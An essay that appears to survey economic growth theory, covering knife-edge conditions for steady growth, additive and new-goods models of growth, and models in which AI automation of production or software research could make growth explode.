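The standard replication argument, that a second copy of a factory doubles output, is a good reason why the exponents on capital and labour should sum to exactly 1. Strictly, the argument shows only that output at least doubles, since one large factory may be more efficient than two small ones. The copy also needs its own land, so in Lee's model of a farming economy, where land is fixed, doubling the number of people less than doubles output.

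The argument also does not support AK models unless investment can produce every input, including a substitute for labour, because these models require constant returns to accumulable inputs alone.

Semi-endogenous growth, by contrast, doesn't need this equality. Suppose the exponents on capital and labour are one third and two thirds, population grows by 1 percent a year and ideas by 0.5 percent. Income per person then grows by 0.5 percent a year. Raising labour's exponent to 0.7 violates constant returns but increases that growth rate only to 0.55 percent. Replication matters to the theory only because it justifies assuming increasing returns to machines, workers and ideas together. Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, treats these increasing returns as one of two ingredients of growth. The other is linear population growth, which does not raise income per person by itself.

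To judge which linear equation is plausible, Jones asks of each whether doubling the quantity that accumulates, with people's behaviour held constant, would also double its yearly increase. Physical capital fails this test because its exponent is about one third. Lucas's human capital would pass if a person who studies ten hours a week learned twice as much in those hours after becoming twice as skilled. Jones thinks it more natural to expect the same gain as before, which would make the exponent 0. Workers do earn a roughly constant percentage more for each extra year of schooling, but Jones thinks a different equation for skill captures this evidence better than one with an exponent of 1. For ideas, he finds little intuition or evidence in favour of φ = 1.

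Population does best on this test. If the number of people doubles and their habits stay the same, they have twice as many children. In *Population and Ideas* Jones calls it "a fact of nature" that "people reproduce in proportion to their number". He also argues that a model of ideas needs no other linear equation once it includes observed population growth.

Solow objected, in 2003 comments quoted by Growiec, that birth rates probably depend on population size and that social and environmental limits tend to produce logistic curves. Jones's test is a kind of replication argument, and it has the same weakness as the one about factories. A second island with identical inhabitants would have as many births as the first, but twice as many people on one island would have to share the same land. Growiec adds that the logistic curve is the best model for isolated animal populations, and asks whether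 people are so different.

The history of population growth is also evidence against an exponent of 1. In Kremer's (1993) model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Technology limits how many people the land can support, so the growth rate of population is proportional to that of technology. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size, so η = 2. Although people were always born to people, population did not follow a linear law because better technology changed how many survived.

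The equation dL/dt = (b − d)L, where b is the birth rate and d the death rate, holds for any population without migration. It produces exponential growth only if b − d stays constant as the population grows. Jones's argument from reproduction supports the equation more than it supports a constant b − d, and he says that it does not guarantee a positive rate of population growth forever.

That qualification has become more important. Jones (2022) notes in *The End of Economic Growth* that women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. If the same becomes true of the whole world, n turns negative, and standard models predict that living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. If φ = 0, λ = 0.5, ideas grow at first by 2 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas never exceeds five times its starting level. Growth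 ends even though the population equation is exactly linear (η = 1), because n has fallen below the threshold of zero.

Some economists would assume a linear equation for ideas rather than for population. Growiec cites studies by Ha and Howitt in 2007 and Madsen in 2008 whose results favour the models in which extra researchers spread out over a growing number of products. These results might make linearity more plausible for ideas than for population.

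### How close to linear growth has to be

An exponent close to 1 may be enough to match the data, since they cover a finite period. Jones wants a model to match about 125 years of steady American growth, and he expects this to require a "nearly linear" equation. The 18-fold rise in income per person between 1850 and the early 2000s gives a rough idea of how close to linear the equation must be. If income followed dX/dt = aX^φ with a constant a, such a rise would increase the growth rate by a third at φ = 1.1 and cut it by a quarter at φ = 0.9. At φ = 1.01, growth would rise only from, say, 2 percent a year to 2.06. Ordinary fluctuations are larger than that. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones puts average growth at 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007 but at 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995.

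A finite horizon gives only limited protection because, as Growiec points out, a steeper added term can make growth explode sooner. If the term 0.00001X² in the earlier example becomes 0.00001X^11, the explosion moves from year 380 to year 38. A long record of steady growth can rule out a term that would have had a visible effect by now, but not one that becomes important only at income levels no country has reached.

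Explaining steady US growth may not require even near-linearity. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since the Second World War to population growth in the countries that produce ideas, and the other 80 percent to rising education and a rising share of workers in research. He compares this with a Solow economy in which people invest a larger share of output every year. Each increase raises growth only temporarily, but a series of increases can hold it at a constant rate well above its long-run level. Neither education nor the share of workers in research can rise forever. But the share in research still seems small, and China and India are adding researchers, so growth could stay steady for a long time without following a balanced growth path.

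## Can lasting growth be explained without a knife-edge?

Growiec's theorem shows that any model with a balanced growth path contains an exact condition. It does not specify where in the model the condition lies or whether some economic force might bring it about. It also covers only models in which at least one variable grows exponentially. Some economists have therefore looked for forces that would hold growth steady over a range of parameter values, while others have asked whether lasting growth has to be exponential.

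### Returns that settle down in the long run

In the idea production function, the exponent φ on existing ideas does not vary with the number of ideas. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, drop that restriction. They write dA/dt = H(A, L), where L is the number of people and H can be almost any function, and examine the growth rate H(A, L)/A as A becomes very large. If it tends to a positive constant, ideas grow forever even with a constant population. If it tends to zero, lasting growth needs a growing population, as in Jones's theory. Returns to knowledge may rise, fall or alternate as A grows.

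Their example is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, ε, between ideas and people:

dA/dt = [(bA)^((ε−1)/ε) + (cL)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Suppose b and cL are both 0.01. At ε = 2, ideas can easily replace researchers, and the growth rate is (0.1 + 0.1/√A)². It is 4 percent when A = 1, falls to 1.2 percent by A = 100 and approaches 1 percent, the value of b. At ε = 0.5, researchers are a bottleneck, and the growth rate is 0.01/(1 + A), which approaches zero as A grows.

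Any ε above 1 is enough for lasting growth, so the condition looks like a threshold. The long-run growth rate, b, also doesn't depend on the number of researchers, as long as that number grows more slowly than b, so the model avoids the scale effect that Jones's evidence contradicts.

But the positive limit is itself a knife-edge because, as Groth points out, returns that become constant only in the limit are as fragile as returns that are constant throughout. Once A is large, the example is almost the same as dA/dt = bA. Replacing A with A^0.95 inside the bracket makes growth eventually fade, and replacing it with A^1.05 makes growth explode. A wide range of values for ε works only because the function already has the right exponent on A. The function also has exactly constant returns to ideas and people together. Groth objects that the replication argument can't justify this, because a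 second laboratory needs its own staff but can use the same ideas.

Dalgaard and Kreiner defend the positive limit by asking why a new piece of knowledge should ever become completely useless for further research. But growth can fade even if new knowledge always remains useful. At φ = 0.9, an extra idea always helps researchers, but its contribution shrinks by 21 percent each time the stock of ideas grows tenfold. For the limit to be positive, that contribution must level off above zero. Martin Weitzman suggested a possible reason in 1998. If researchers find new ideas by combining old ones, the possible combinations multiply much faster than the ideas do, and growth is limited by people's capacity to work through them. Dalgaard and Kreiner cite this model but conclude only that growth "might" then tend to a constant.

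They also see little hope of measuring ε. Data on inputs and outputs cannot separate the elasticity from changes in technology, and even a reliable estimate below 1 would not rule out a value above 1 later.

### New firms that absorb the extra returns

In the growth models of the late 1990s, the number of products rises with the population, so extra researchers spread over more products. Li showed that these models produce steady growth only if the spillovers between kinds of research have exact values. Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, generalizes such models and obtains steady growth for what he calls a "thick set" of parameter values, even when production is more than linear in the factor that drives growth. The economy also converges to steady growth from any starting point. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, allow increasing, constant or decreasing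 returns to the knowledge that firms accumulate, and each firm's own returns to innovation still end up constant.

A simplified model shows how entry can do this. Let Z be the knowledge of a typical firm, N the number of firms and Z^κ L their total sales, where κ measures the returns to knowledge. Each firm sells Z^κ L/N and invests a share s of its sales in more knowledge. The growth rate of Z is then

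g_Z = sZ^(κ−1) L/N

With N and L fixed, growth fades if κ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1, as in the models of the 1980s. If new firms can enter, they do so whenever sales per firm cover the cost of catching up with existing firms. If this cost is proportional to Z, entry takes sales away from existing firms until sales per firm equal mZ, where m is a constant. The growth rate is then sm, whatever the value of κ.

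If sm is 2 percent and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the number of firms grows by 1.4 percent a year at κ = 1.2 and by 0.8 percent at κ = 0.9. Stronger returns to knowledge attract more firms, so each firm's share of the market shrinks, which keeps the reward for innovation inside the firm constant.

The exact condition now applies to the cost of entry. If that cost rises with Z^1.05 instead of Z, the growth rate becomes smZ^0.05 and growth explodes. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) describes the same danger in a related model. If entry costs rose faster than the profits from each product, fewer firms would enter, population growth would keep increasing the number of developers per product, and growth would explode.

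That paper ties entry costs to profits by assuming that it takes a fixed amount of labour to create a product. Wages rise with productivity, so the cost of entry does too. The assumption fits American evidence that the number of firms rises with the population while research staff per firm stays about the same. In the simplified model, however, wages rise with Z^κ rather than Z, so the assumption produces steady growth only at κ = 1, not across a range of returns to knowledge.

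Critics also object that such models can make new products look harmful. When κ is above 1, only the arrival of new firms prevents explosive growth. With κ = 1.2, a constant population and initial growth of 2 percent, knowledge would become infinite in 250 years if a government froze the number of firms. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on an online forum, credits Tom Davidson with noticing in 2021 what Peretto's model implies, for most parameter values, about a fixed range of products. Societies may spread their research too thinly, but it is hard to believe that capping new products would be enough to produce unlimited growth.

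### Growth that lasts but slows down

Lasting growth is easier to explain if the growth rate can fall over time. *When economic growth is less than exponential* (Groth, Koch and Steger, 2009) studies "regular growth", in which the growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to the growth rate itself. The constant of proportionality, β, is 0 for exponential growth and 1 when output rises by the same amount every year.

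Groth and colleagues fitted this pattern to postwar income per person in rich countries. The estimates of β range from 0.17 in Britain, where growth starts at 2.3 percent in 1951, to 1.43 in Germany, where it starts at 12.4 percent. With these values, after 70 years growth is 1.8 percent in Britain, where income has risen about fourfold, and 0.9 percent in Germany, where it has risen about sixfold. The fit is close, but they don't claim that it is better than the fit of a gradual return to exponential growth. Germany's recovery from the war would look much the same under either pattern.

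Growiec's reply was that regular growth still needs an equation of an exact form. It may also need an exact discount rate on later welfare. In Groth and colleagues' version of Jones's model, a planner chooses how many people do research. With φ below 1 and a constant population, everyone eventually leaves research and consumption stops growing if the planner gives the welfare of later generations even slightly less weight than that of the present one. Growth lasts only if the discount is exactly zero. Frank Ramsey made a moral argument for a zero discount in 1928, but households and firms need not follow it. If a fixed share of people did research regardless of the discount, growth would last at any φ below 1. Groth and colleagues concede that they have reduced the number of troublesome knife-edges without eliminating them.

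Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity has grown by constant amounts, as it would at β = 1. On a scale where American total factor productivity was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year. The growth rate was therefore 2.45 percent at first and about 0.9 percent by 2019. On Philippon's account, the rate fell only because the annual gain stayed the same while the level of productivity rose. Economists who expect exponential growth regard the decline as a puzzle.

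He tested the idea with forecasts. A straight line fitted to the years 1947–1983 predicts American productivity from 1984 to 2019 much better than an exponential curve fitted to the same years. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating the trend each year. The straight line was more accurate in every country, and the exponential curve's errors were typically 30 to 60 percent larger.

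Living standards can still rise by larger amounts each year, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest in more capital. If the exponent on capital is one third, output per worker eventually grows in proportion to productivity raised to the power 1.5, although its percentage growth rate tends to zero.

Philippon thinks economists too readily assume that ideas multiply one another. A better microscope may help researchers find new drugs that improve people's health, but growth becomes exponential only if those drugs in turn help to build better microscopes. He finds such feedback loops hard to imagine in services "short of a true AI revolution".

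In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) statistically compare models of exponential and additive growth. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the linearity critique.) They initially gave exponential growth a 90 percent probability, then revised it according to how well each model had forecast American productivity ten years ahead. Data up to about 1970 hardly changed the odds, partly because growth had sped up around 1930. By the end of the sample in 2022, the probability of additive growth was close to 1. The additive model also had smaller forecast errors in all but one of 23 countries.

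A participant in an online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* objects that the straight line does better than an exponential because of how the models treat errors, and that the result should not count heavily against exponential growth. For example, an exponential forecast made after a few unusually good years compounds the mistake. Jones and colleagues tried several other assumptions about trends and volatility, and additive growth did better each time, which somewhat weakens the objection. But they admit that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards less strongly than an exponential.

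They also infer that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. That would follow if research input had been constant, but it has grown. If the number of researchers rises by 4 percent a year and λ = 0.5, constant yearly gains in productivity imply φ = −1 when productivity is growing by 2 percent a year. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that additive growth does not explain why so many more researchers have failed to speed up progress.

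Whatever the exponent is, additive growth doesn't depend on its being exactly right. At φ = 0.05 or −0.05, productivity would rise by nearly constant amounts for a long time and would still increase without limit. The difficulty comes from the longer record, because yearly gains have occasionally jumped. Philippon finds three breaks, two in Britain and one in the United States. With productivity in each country set to 1 in 1890, he obtains roughly these figures:

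| Break | Level of productivity | Yearly gain afterwards | Gain relative to level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1650 | 0.4 | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| Britain, about 1830 | 0.7 | 0.0058 | 0.82% |
| United States, about 1930 | 1.75 | 0.057 | 3.26% |

He attributes such breaks to widely used technologies, such as electricity. In his long-run model, a break has a chance of perhaps 0.5 to 1 percent each year, and the new yearly gain is proportional to the level of productivity, A, at that moment, which brings back the linear equation. If the new gains rose with A^0.9 instead of A, growth would fade over many breaks, and with A^1.1 it would accelerate.

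Across the three breaks, the yearly gain does not look proportional to the level either. Between 1650 and 1830 the level rose by a factor of 1.75 and the yearly gain by a factor of 4. Between 1830 and 1930 the factors were 2.5 and 10. Both comparisons suggest that the gain rises with about the 2.5th power of the level. Three points, with dates chosen in hindsight, are far too few to establish such a law, but they don't support the idea that growth has been additive, or even exponential, over centuries.

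### Steady measured growth from a steady flow of new goods

Official statistics show output per person growing at a roughly constant percentage rate. Horii accepts this but argues that nothing in the economy has to grow exponentially to produce it. Output consists of thousands of different goods, so statisticians cannot count it directly. They value the goods of two consecutive years at the same prices and calculate the percentage change. They then apply that change to the previous level of real GDP, a procedure called chaining.

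Horii shows that measured growth tends to a positive constant under three conditions:

- New goods keep arriving, although the number per year need not rise.
- Each good becomes cheaper or better with age, relative to newer goods.
- Spending on very old goods dwindles fast enough that total spending on one good over its whole life is finite.

Suppose that money incomes are constant and that new goods appear every year at the same price. After adjustment for quality, a good's price falls by 6 percent in its first year, 3 percent in its second, 1 percent in its third and not at all after that. People spend 30 percent of their income on goods in their first year, 30 percent on goods in their second, 20 percent on goods in their third and 20 percent on older ones. Since total spending is constant, real output grows by roughly the average fall in prices, weighted by spending:

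0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9 percent

A year later every good has aged, but new ones have arrived and people have moved their spending towards them, so output grows by 2.9 percent again. After a century the chained index has risen 17-fold, although no good has become even 10 percent cheaper. If people had kept buying mainly the old goods, growth would have faded as more and more of their spending went to goods that had stopped improving.

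The general formula is

g = −∫x dp / ∫px dτ

where p and x are the price and quantity of a good at age τ, and both integrals run over the good's life. The top measures how much consumers gain from the price falls, and the bottom is everything they spend on the good.

Horii then builds an economy in which these conditions arise from people's choices. Firms become better at making each good according to dq/dt = g₀q^ψ, where q is productivity, which starts at 1 and at first grows at the rate g₀. The elasticity of substitution between goods, ε, is below 1, so people spend less on a good as it becomes cheap. Long-run measured growth is

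g = g₀(ψ − ε) / (1 − ε)

for any ψ above ε and up to 1. With g₀ = 4 percent, ε = 0.4 and ψ = 0.7, the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Changing ψ to 0.69 or 0.71 changes the rate only to 1.93 or 2.07 percent. If ψ is no greater than ε, people continue to spend so much on old goods that growth tends to zero. Horii finds that this limit disappears if people lose interest in older goods at a constant rate.

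The growth rate does not depend on the number of new goods per year. A population twice as large invents twice as many goods a year, but it also has twice as many existing goods, so the growth rate stays the same. Horii suggests this could help explain why measured growth has been so stable while populations and research productivity have changed.

Growiec's theorem does not apply to Horii's model because the theorem requires at least one variable in the model's equations to grow exponentially. In Horii's model, the number of goods rises by a constant amount each year, and the productivity of each good grows ever more slowly. Only the GDP index grows exponentially, and nothing in the economy depends on its level. The index obeys the linear equation dY/dt = gY, but the exponent on Y is exactly 1 because statisticians calculate each year's level by multiplying the previous year's level by a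 growth factor. Interest is proportional to the balance of a savings account for the same kind of reason. Groth notes that the linear equation can also come from accounting in models with an exhaustible natural resource.

Horii's basic model assumes a constant population and φ = 0 in the equation for new goods. According to Horii, later work extends the main idea to any φ below 1 and to changing populations, so it doesn't seem to require a knife-edge value of φ or of population growth. The model's conditions can still fail, and measured growth would end if inventors ran out of new kinds of goods.

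The solution also changes what steady growth means. In the basic model, people's welfare at each moment rises in the long run by a constant amount per year, while GDP rises by a constant percentage. Inventing twice as many goods a year would double the yearly gain in welfare but leave GDP growth unchanged. Advertising that drew people from old goods to new ones could raise GDP growth even if the new goods were no more attractive. Horii accepts that GDP growth is a poor guide to long-run welfare gains in this model, so his theory can explain steady growth in measured GDP without showing that people become better off at the same rate.

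## How do models of AI produce explosive growth?

Economists who model artificial intelligence mostly keep Jones's equation for ideas and change who does the research. The number of human researchers does not depend on the level of technology, so if that number is fixed and φ is below 1, growth fades. If machines do the research, better technology increases the amount of research, because a richer economy can afford more machines and better software gets more work out of each one. This effect adds to the exponent on A, which can then exceed 1 even though φ does not.

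### A loop between machines and ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe such an economy with three equations. (One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, of the linearity critique.)

Y = A^θ K^α L^(1−α)

dK/dt = sY − δK

dA/dt = K^κ S^λ A^φ

People invest a share s of output, and a share δ of capital wears out each year. The number of workers, L, and the number of researchers, S, are fixed. The exponent θ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and the exponent κ measures how strongly machines raise the output of research. κ had a different meaning in Peretto's model.

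Aghion and colleagues interpret α and κ as the shares of tasks that machines perform, following a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. They model AI only as a rise in α or κ. Suppose that making a product takes 100 equally important tasks, that output is their geometric average, and that machines do 40 of the tasks. Output then depends on K^0.4 and L^0.6. If machines take over another 10 tasks, both exponents become 0.5.

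The economics lies in the assumptions: Cobb–Douglas functions, a constant investment rate, a fixed level of automation, and a φ below 1 that stays the same however large A becomes. The Cobb–Douglas form is what makes partial automation so powerful. It sets ε to 1, whereas with ε below 1 the remaining human tasks would hold growth back. Once these assumptions are in place, the rest is deduction. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

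θκ / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the stock of ideas is 1 percent larger than it would otherwise be. Output is then θ percent higher, so people invest more, and the extra machines raise output and investment again. If α is one half, a first gain of 1 percent in output leads to further gains of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. In general, capital ends up θ/(1 − α) percent higher. Each extra percent of capital raises the stock of ideas by κ/(1 − φ) percent in the long run. The product of these two numbers is the loop gain, the percentage increase in ideas that the original 1 percent produces after one trip round the loop. If the loop gain is above 1, each trip adds more than the last.

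Growth is steady only if the gain is exactly 1, which is a knife-edge condition. The earlier example of research with machines, where growth was steady only if two exponents summed to 1, is the special case θ = 1 − α.

### Proving the condition

The condition is right, but Aghion and colleagues' published proof contains an error. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones suspected that a neater proof existed and used the problem to test AI models. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) includes the answer that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him on 13 December 2025.

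That proof begins by replacing capital and ideas with powers of themselves:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

By the chain rule, dk/dt equals (1 − α)K^(−α) times dK/dt. The factor K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the production function, so capital's diminishing returns drop out of its own equation. A^φ drops out of the equation for ideas in the same way. Leaving wear and tear aside for now, the result is

dk/dt = c₁a^n, with n = θ/(1 − φ)

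da/dt = c₂k^m, with m = κ/(1 − α)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The speed of each variable now depends only on the other one, and mn is the loop gain.

ChatGPT next differentiated the second equation to eliminate k. Dividing the first equation by the second is quicker and leads to the same place:

k^m dk = (c₁/c₂) a^n da

Integrating both sides makes k^(m+1) a fixed multiple of a^(n+1), plus a constant that hardly matters once a is large. So k eventually grows in proportion to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). Putting this into the equation for a gives

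da/dt ≈ Ca^p, with p = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

where C is another constant. This is the single equation with three outcomes from the start of the subject, and it has a finite-time singularity if p is above 1. That requires mn + m > m + 1, or simply mn > 1.

Wear and tear slows the explosion but cannot prevent it. Ideas never wear out in this model, so a keeps rising, and the amount of capital k that investment can maintain rises in proportion to a^n. Even if capital only kept up with that amount, da/dt would rise with a^(mn), which still produces an explosion because mn is above 1.

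If α = κ = φ = 0.5, the loop gain is 2θ. In an example with no depreciation, where ideas and capital both start by growing at 2 percent a year, they keep growing at that rate forever if θ = 0.5. If θ = 1, they become infinite after about 238 years, even though machines never do more than half of the tasks in production or research.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive the condition in a few lines by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. With θ = 1, K is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^(κ/(1−α)−β), which rises with A if κ/(1 − α) exceeds β. This assumption gives the right condition but overstates how quickly growth accelerates, because capital falls behind output during an explosion. In the example with θ = 1, the growth rate of ideas rises with A^0.5 under this assumption, but with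 A^0.25 in the full solution. The faulty published proof also overstated the acceleration, implying that capital's growth rate rises at least as fast as K^(1/2), but it rises with K^(1/6).

### When capital's exponent and the returns to research exceed 1

The condition becomes simpler if machines do all the research. They then replace people as the research input, so the exponent λ belongs to capital and κ = λ. Setting θ = 1 costs nothing, because it only means measuring technology by how much it multiplies output. The loop gain is then λ/[(1 − α)β], or r/(1 − α), and growth explodes if

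α + r > 1

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same condition from a slightly different model, in which society spends a fixed share of yearly output on research instead of using its stock of machines. They set r to 0.32, an estimate for the whole US economy that follows from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). The boundary is therefore α = 0.68.

Capital's exponent is well below that today. At 0.4, the sum is 0.72, so even fully automated research would not make growth explode. A 1 percent improvement in technology would eventually lead to 1.67 percent more capital, which would improve technology by only another 0.53 percent. Partial automation of research would weaken this feedback further. If machines did half of the research tasks, only half of r would count toward the sum, and α would have to exceed 0.84 for growth to explode.

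The required r falls quickly as machines take over the production of goods:

| Capital's exponent, α | Extra capital from 1% better technology | Growth explodes if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 0.6 |
| 0.68 | 3.1% | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 0.05 |
| 1 | no limit | 0 |

The last row describes an economy in which machines can do every job, including building more machines. The replication argument now supports AK models, because investment can duplicate a factory's workforce along with the factory. So α is exactly 1, and full automation provides a good reason for the value that early endogenous growth theorists had assumed. With technology fixed, growth is steady and exponential. If research produces lasting improvements in technology, growth becomes explosive, however small r is.

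A second factory also needs land and minerals, which nobody can manufacture either. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income at less than 5 percent, which suggests an α of about 0.95 under full automation. With r = 0.32, α + r is 1.27, still well above 1. This calculation assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, in which machines and technology can always make up for scarce resources.

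Writers on AI often summarize the condition as "increasing returns to accumulable inputs", which can mislead because increasing returns to machines and ideas are not enough for explosive growth. Even at α = 0.4, doubling both multiplies output by 2.6, but growth doesn't explode because doubling research input does not double the stock of ideas. At r = 0.32, it eventually raises technology by only 25 percent, so ideas enter the sum with a weight of r instead of 1.

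The result also depends on how ideas enter production. Erdil and Besiroglu first try a more general production function, in which output might need ideas and machines in fixed proportions. With constant returns to machines, they can then guarantee an explosion only if r is above one half, and 0.32 is below that threshold. They get the weaker requirement by assuming, as most growth theorists do, that technology multiplies the output of the other inputs.

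### How fast the fully automated economy grows

An economy can meet the condition for explosive growth and still accelerate slowly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the growth rate of output Y rises at least in proportion to Y raised to the power (α + r − 1)/(α + 1/β). For α = 1, r = 0.32 and λ = 1, this power is 0.24. At that minimum pace, output has to grow about 13,000-fold before its growth rate rises tenfold.

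Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast of fast growth instead rests mostly on how cheaply the economy can add AI workers. In a second model, they hold technology fixed and let people invest in both AI workers and ordinary capital. Output then grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the share of output invested and on the cost of an AI system that can replace one worker. They estimate this cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. If people invest 20 percent of output, the economy grows by about 30 percent a year, which is explosive by their definition even though there is no singularity. If an AI worker costs $150,000, growth is only about 6 percent.

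These figures leave out depreciation, which the full formula includes. If AI workers depreciated at 20 percent a year and other capital at 5 percent, the 30 percent rate would fall to about 15 percent. Cheaper computing would raise it again.

Trammell and Korinek show that growth can be very fast even if research never speeds up and α stays below 1. If technology improves at a constant rate g, output eventually grows at g/(1 − α). With technology improving by 1 percent a year, automation that raised α from one third to 0.95 would eventually raise growth from 1.5 to 20 percent a year, where it would stay.

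If α is 1 and technology keeps improving at a constant rate g, growth accelerates. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, output is AK and grows at the rate g + sA, ignoring depreciation. As A rises exponentially, so does the growth rate. They call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. A Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, requires research to speed up as the economy grows.

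All these models assume that people keep investing much of their income even as they become vastly richer. Trammell and Korinek check this assumption for the fully automated economy. Savers earn a high return when machines reproduce quickly, and under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

### Better software on the same chips

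The loop through capital requires factories, which take time to build. AI companies might avoid this delay by improving software alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI systems do more and faster research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and how this workforce then develops still better systems. Computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but people did most of the work. The software loop becomes much stronger as AI systems do more of the work themselves.

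The simplest model takes the number of chips, C, as fixed and assumes that AI does all the research. A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. The amount of AI labour is therefore CA. Using it as the research input in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = ν(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = νC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A was 1 − β with human researchers and is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. This is the same condition as in the α = 0 row of the table, because this loop doesn't involve adding capital. However, r has a different value here because it measures the returns to research on software, not on technology in the whole economy.

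Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If λ = 1 and r = 1.2, doubling total research multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or 2.3. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but an AI workforce 2.3 times as large can finish it in 87 percent of the time. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. If r = 0.8, doubling total research multiplies efficiency by only 1.74, so each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

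Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that r for software is around 1, and that this loop has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits, so they see an explosion as the steep part of an S-shaped curve. The equation has no such limit because it assumes a constant β.

Treating AI labour as a simple quantity is another strong assumption. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this assumption makes quantity a perfect substitute for quality, so that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which lets AI do more of the tasks it can already do, from capability, which lets it do new ones. The condition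 on efficiency is r > 1, as in the simple model. Progress in capability must also pass its own threshold, because otherwise tasks that only people can do would become bottlenecks.

An explosion in software would not necessarily cause an explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself so fast that its cognitive ability becomes infinite in finite time. When physical tasks are essential to production, output also becomes infinite only if the AI can raise productivity at those tasks without limit.

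### Whether machines face the same returns as people

The conclusion that automated research alone would not make growth explode depends on using an r measured from human research. Trammell and Korinek use that value, about one third, for an economy in which production still needs people and capital cannot easily replace them, so output is roughly proportional to AL. With fully automated research, the exponent on A is again 1 + λ − β, and growth explodes only if r is above 1. When r is one third, long-run growth in technology still requires a growing population, but automation raises the growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

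They then give several reasons why r might be higher for machines. When a laboratory doubles its human staff, the researchers communicate slowly and often duplicate one another's work. If it doubled its computing power, it could run a single larger system instead, so λ might be higher. Ideas may also become harder to find partly because people cannot hold large combinations of earlier ideas in mind. AI might have less trouble doing so, which would reduce β.

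As more people have gone into research, their average ability has probably fallen, so the measured returns to research understate what equally able researchers would have achieved. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu corrected for this in 2024 and, according to Trammell and Korinek, obtained an r of about 0.6. An AI company can avoid this decline in ability by running many copies of its best model. With r = 0.6 and α = 0.4, the sum is 1, so the economy that was well below the boundary at r = 0.32 is now on it, even though machines do no more of the work in production than before.

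Aghion and colleagues agree that machines might cope better with the growing burden of knowledge, but doubt this would overcome every obstacle. If ideas become harder to find because people have already discovered the easy ones, AI would face the same shortage. AI might be a better fisherman, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Some knowledge may also come only from producing and using things. Trammell and Korinek note that even huge numbers of virtual researchers could then run short of new information if the rest of the economy grew slowly.

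Automation could still cause a burst of research without a lasting explosion. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Even with r at one third, a tenfold rise in research input would eventually double the level of technology. The burst might also hasten the automation of production, after which a low r would no longer prevent an explosion.

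### How forecasters used the results

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used these models to examine whether economics rules out growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year by 2100. The steady growth of rich countries suggests that it does. The longer record suggests that it does not, because growth has accelerated over time. Growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900.

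Davidson explained both records with the loop in Kremer's model, in which people find ideas and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. The loop sped up growth until around 1880, when higher output stopped leading to larger populations in richer countries. AI workers could restore the loop because they would be an accumulable input, so higher output could again lead to more workers.

The historical part of this argument is less certain than the mathematics. In its favour, Davidson cites Kremer's comparison of five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Those that started with larger populations had more advanced technology by 1500, as the loop predicts. But a model of the loop that David Roodman fitted to world output did not predict how quickly growth rose around the industrial revolution. Growth may therefore have increased in a few separate steps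 with different causes. The prediction for AI does not depend on whether it did, because the prediction follows from equations that economists also use for modern growth. But if the loop did not drive past growth, there is less historical reason to trust those equations so far outside recent experience.

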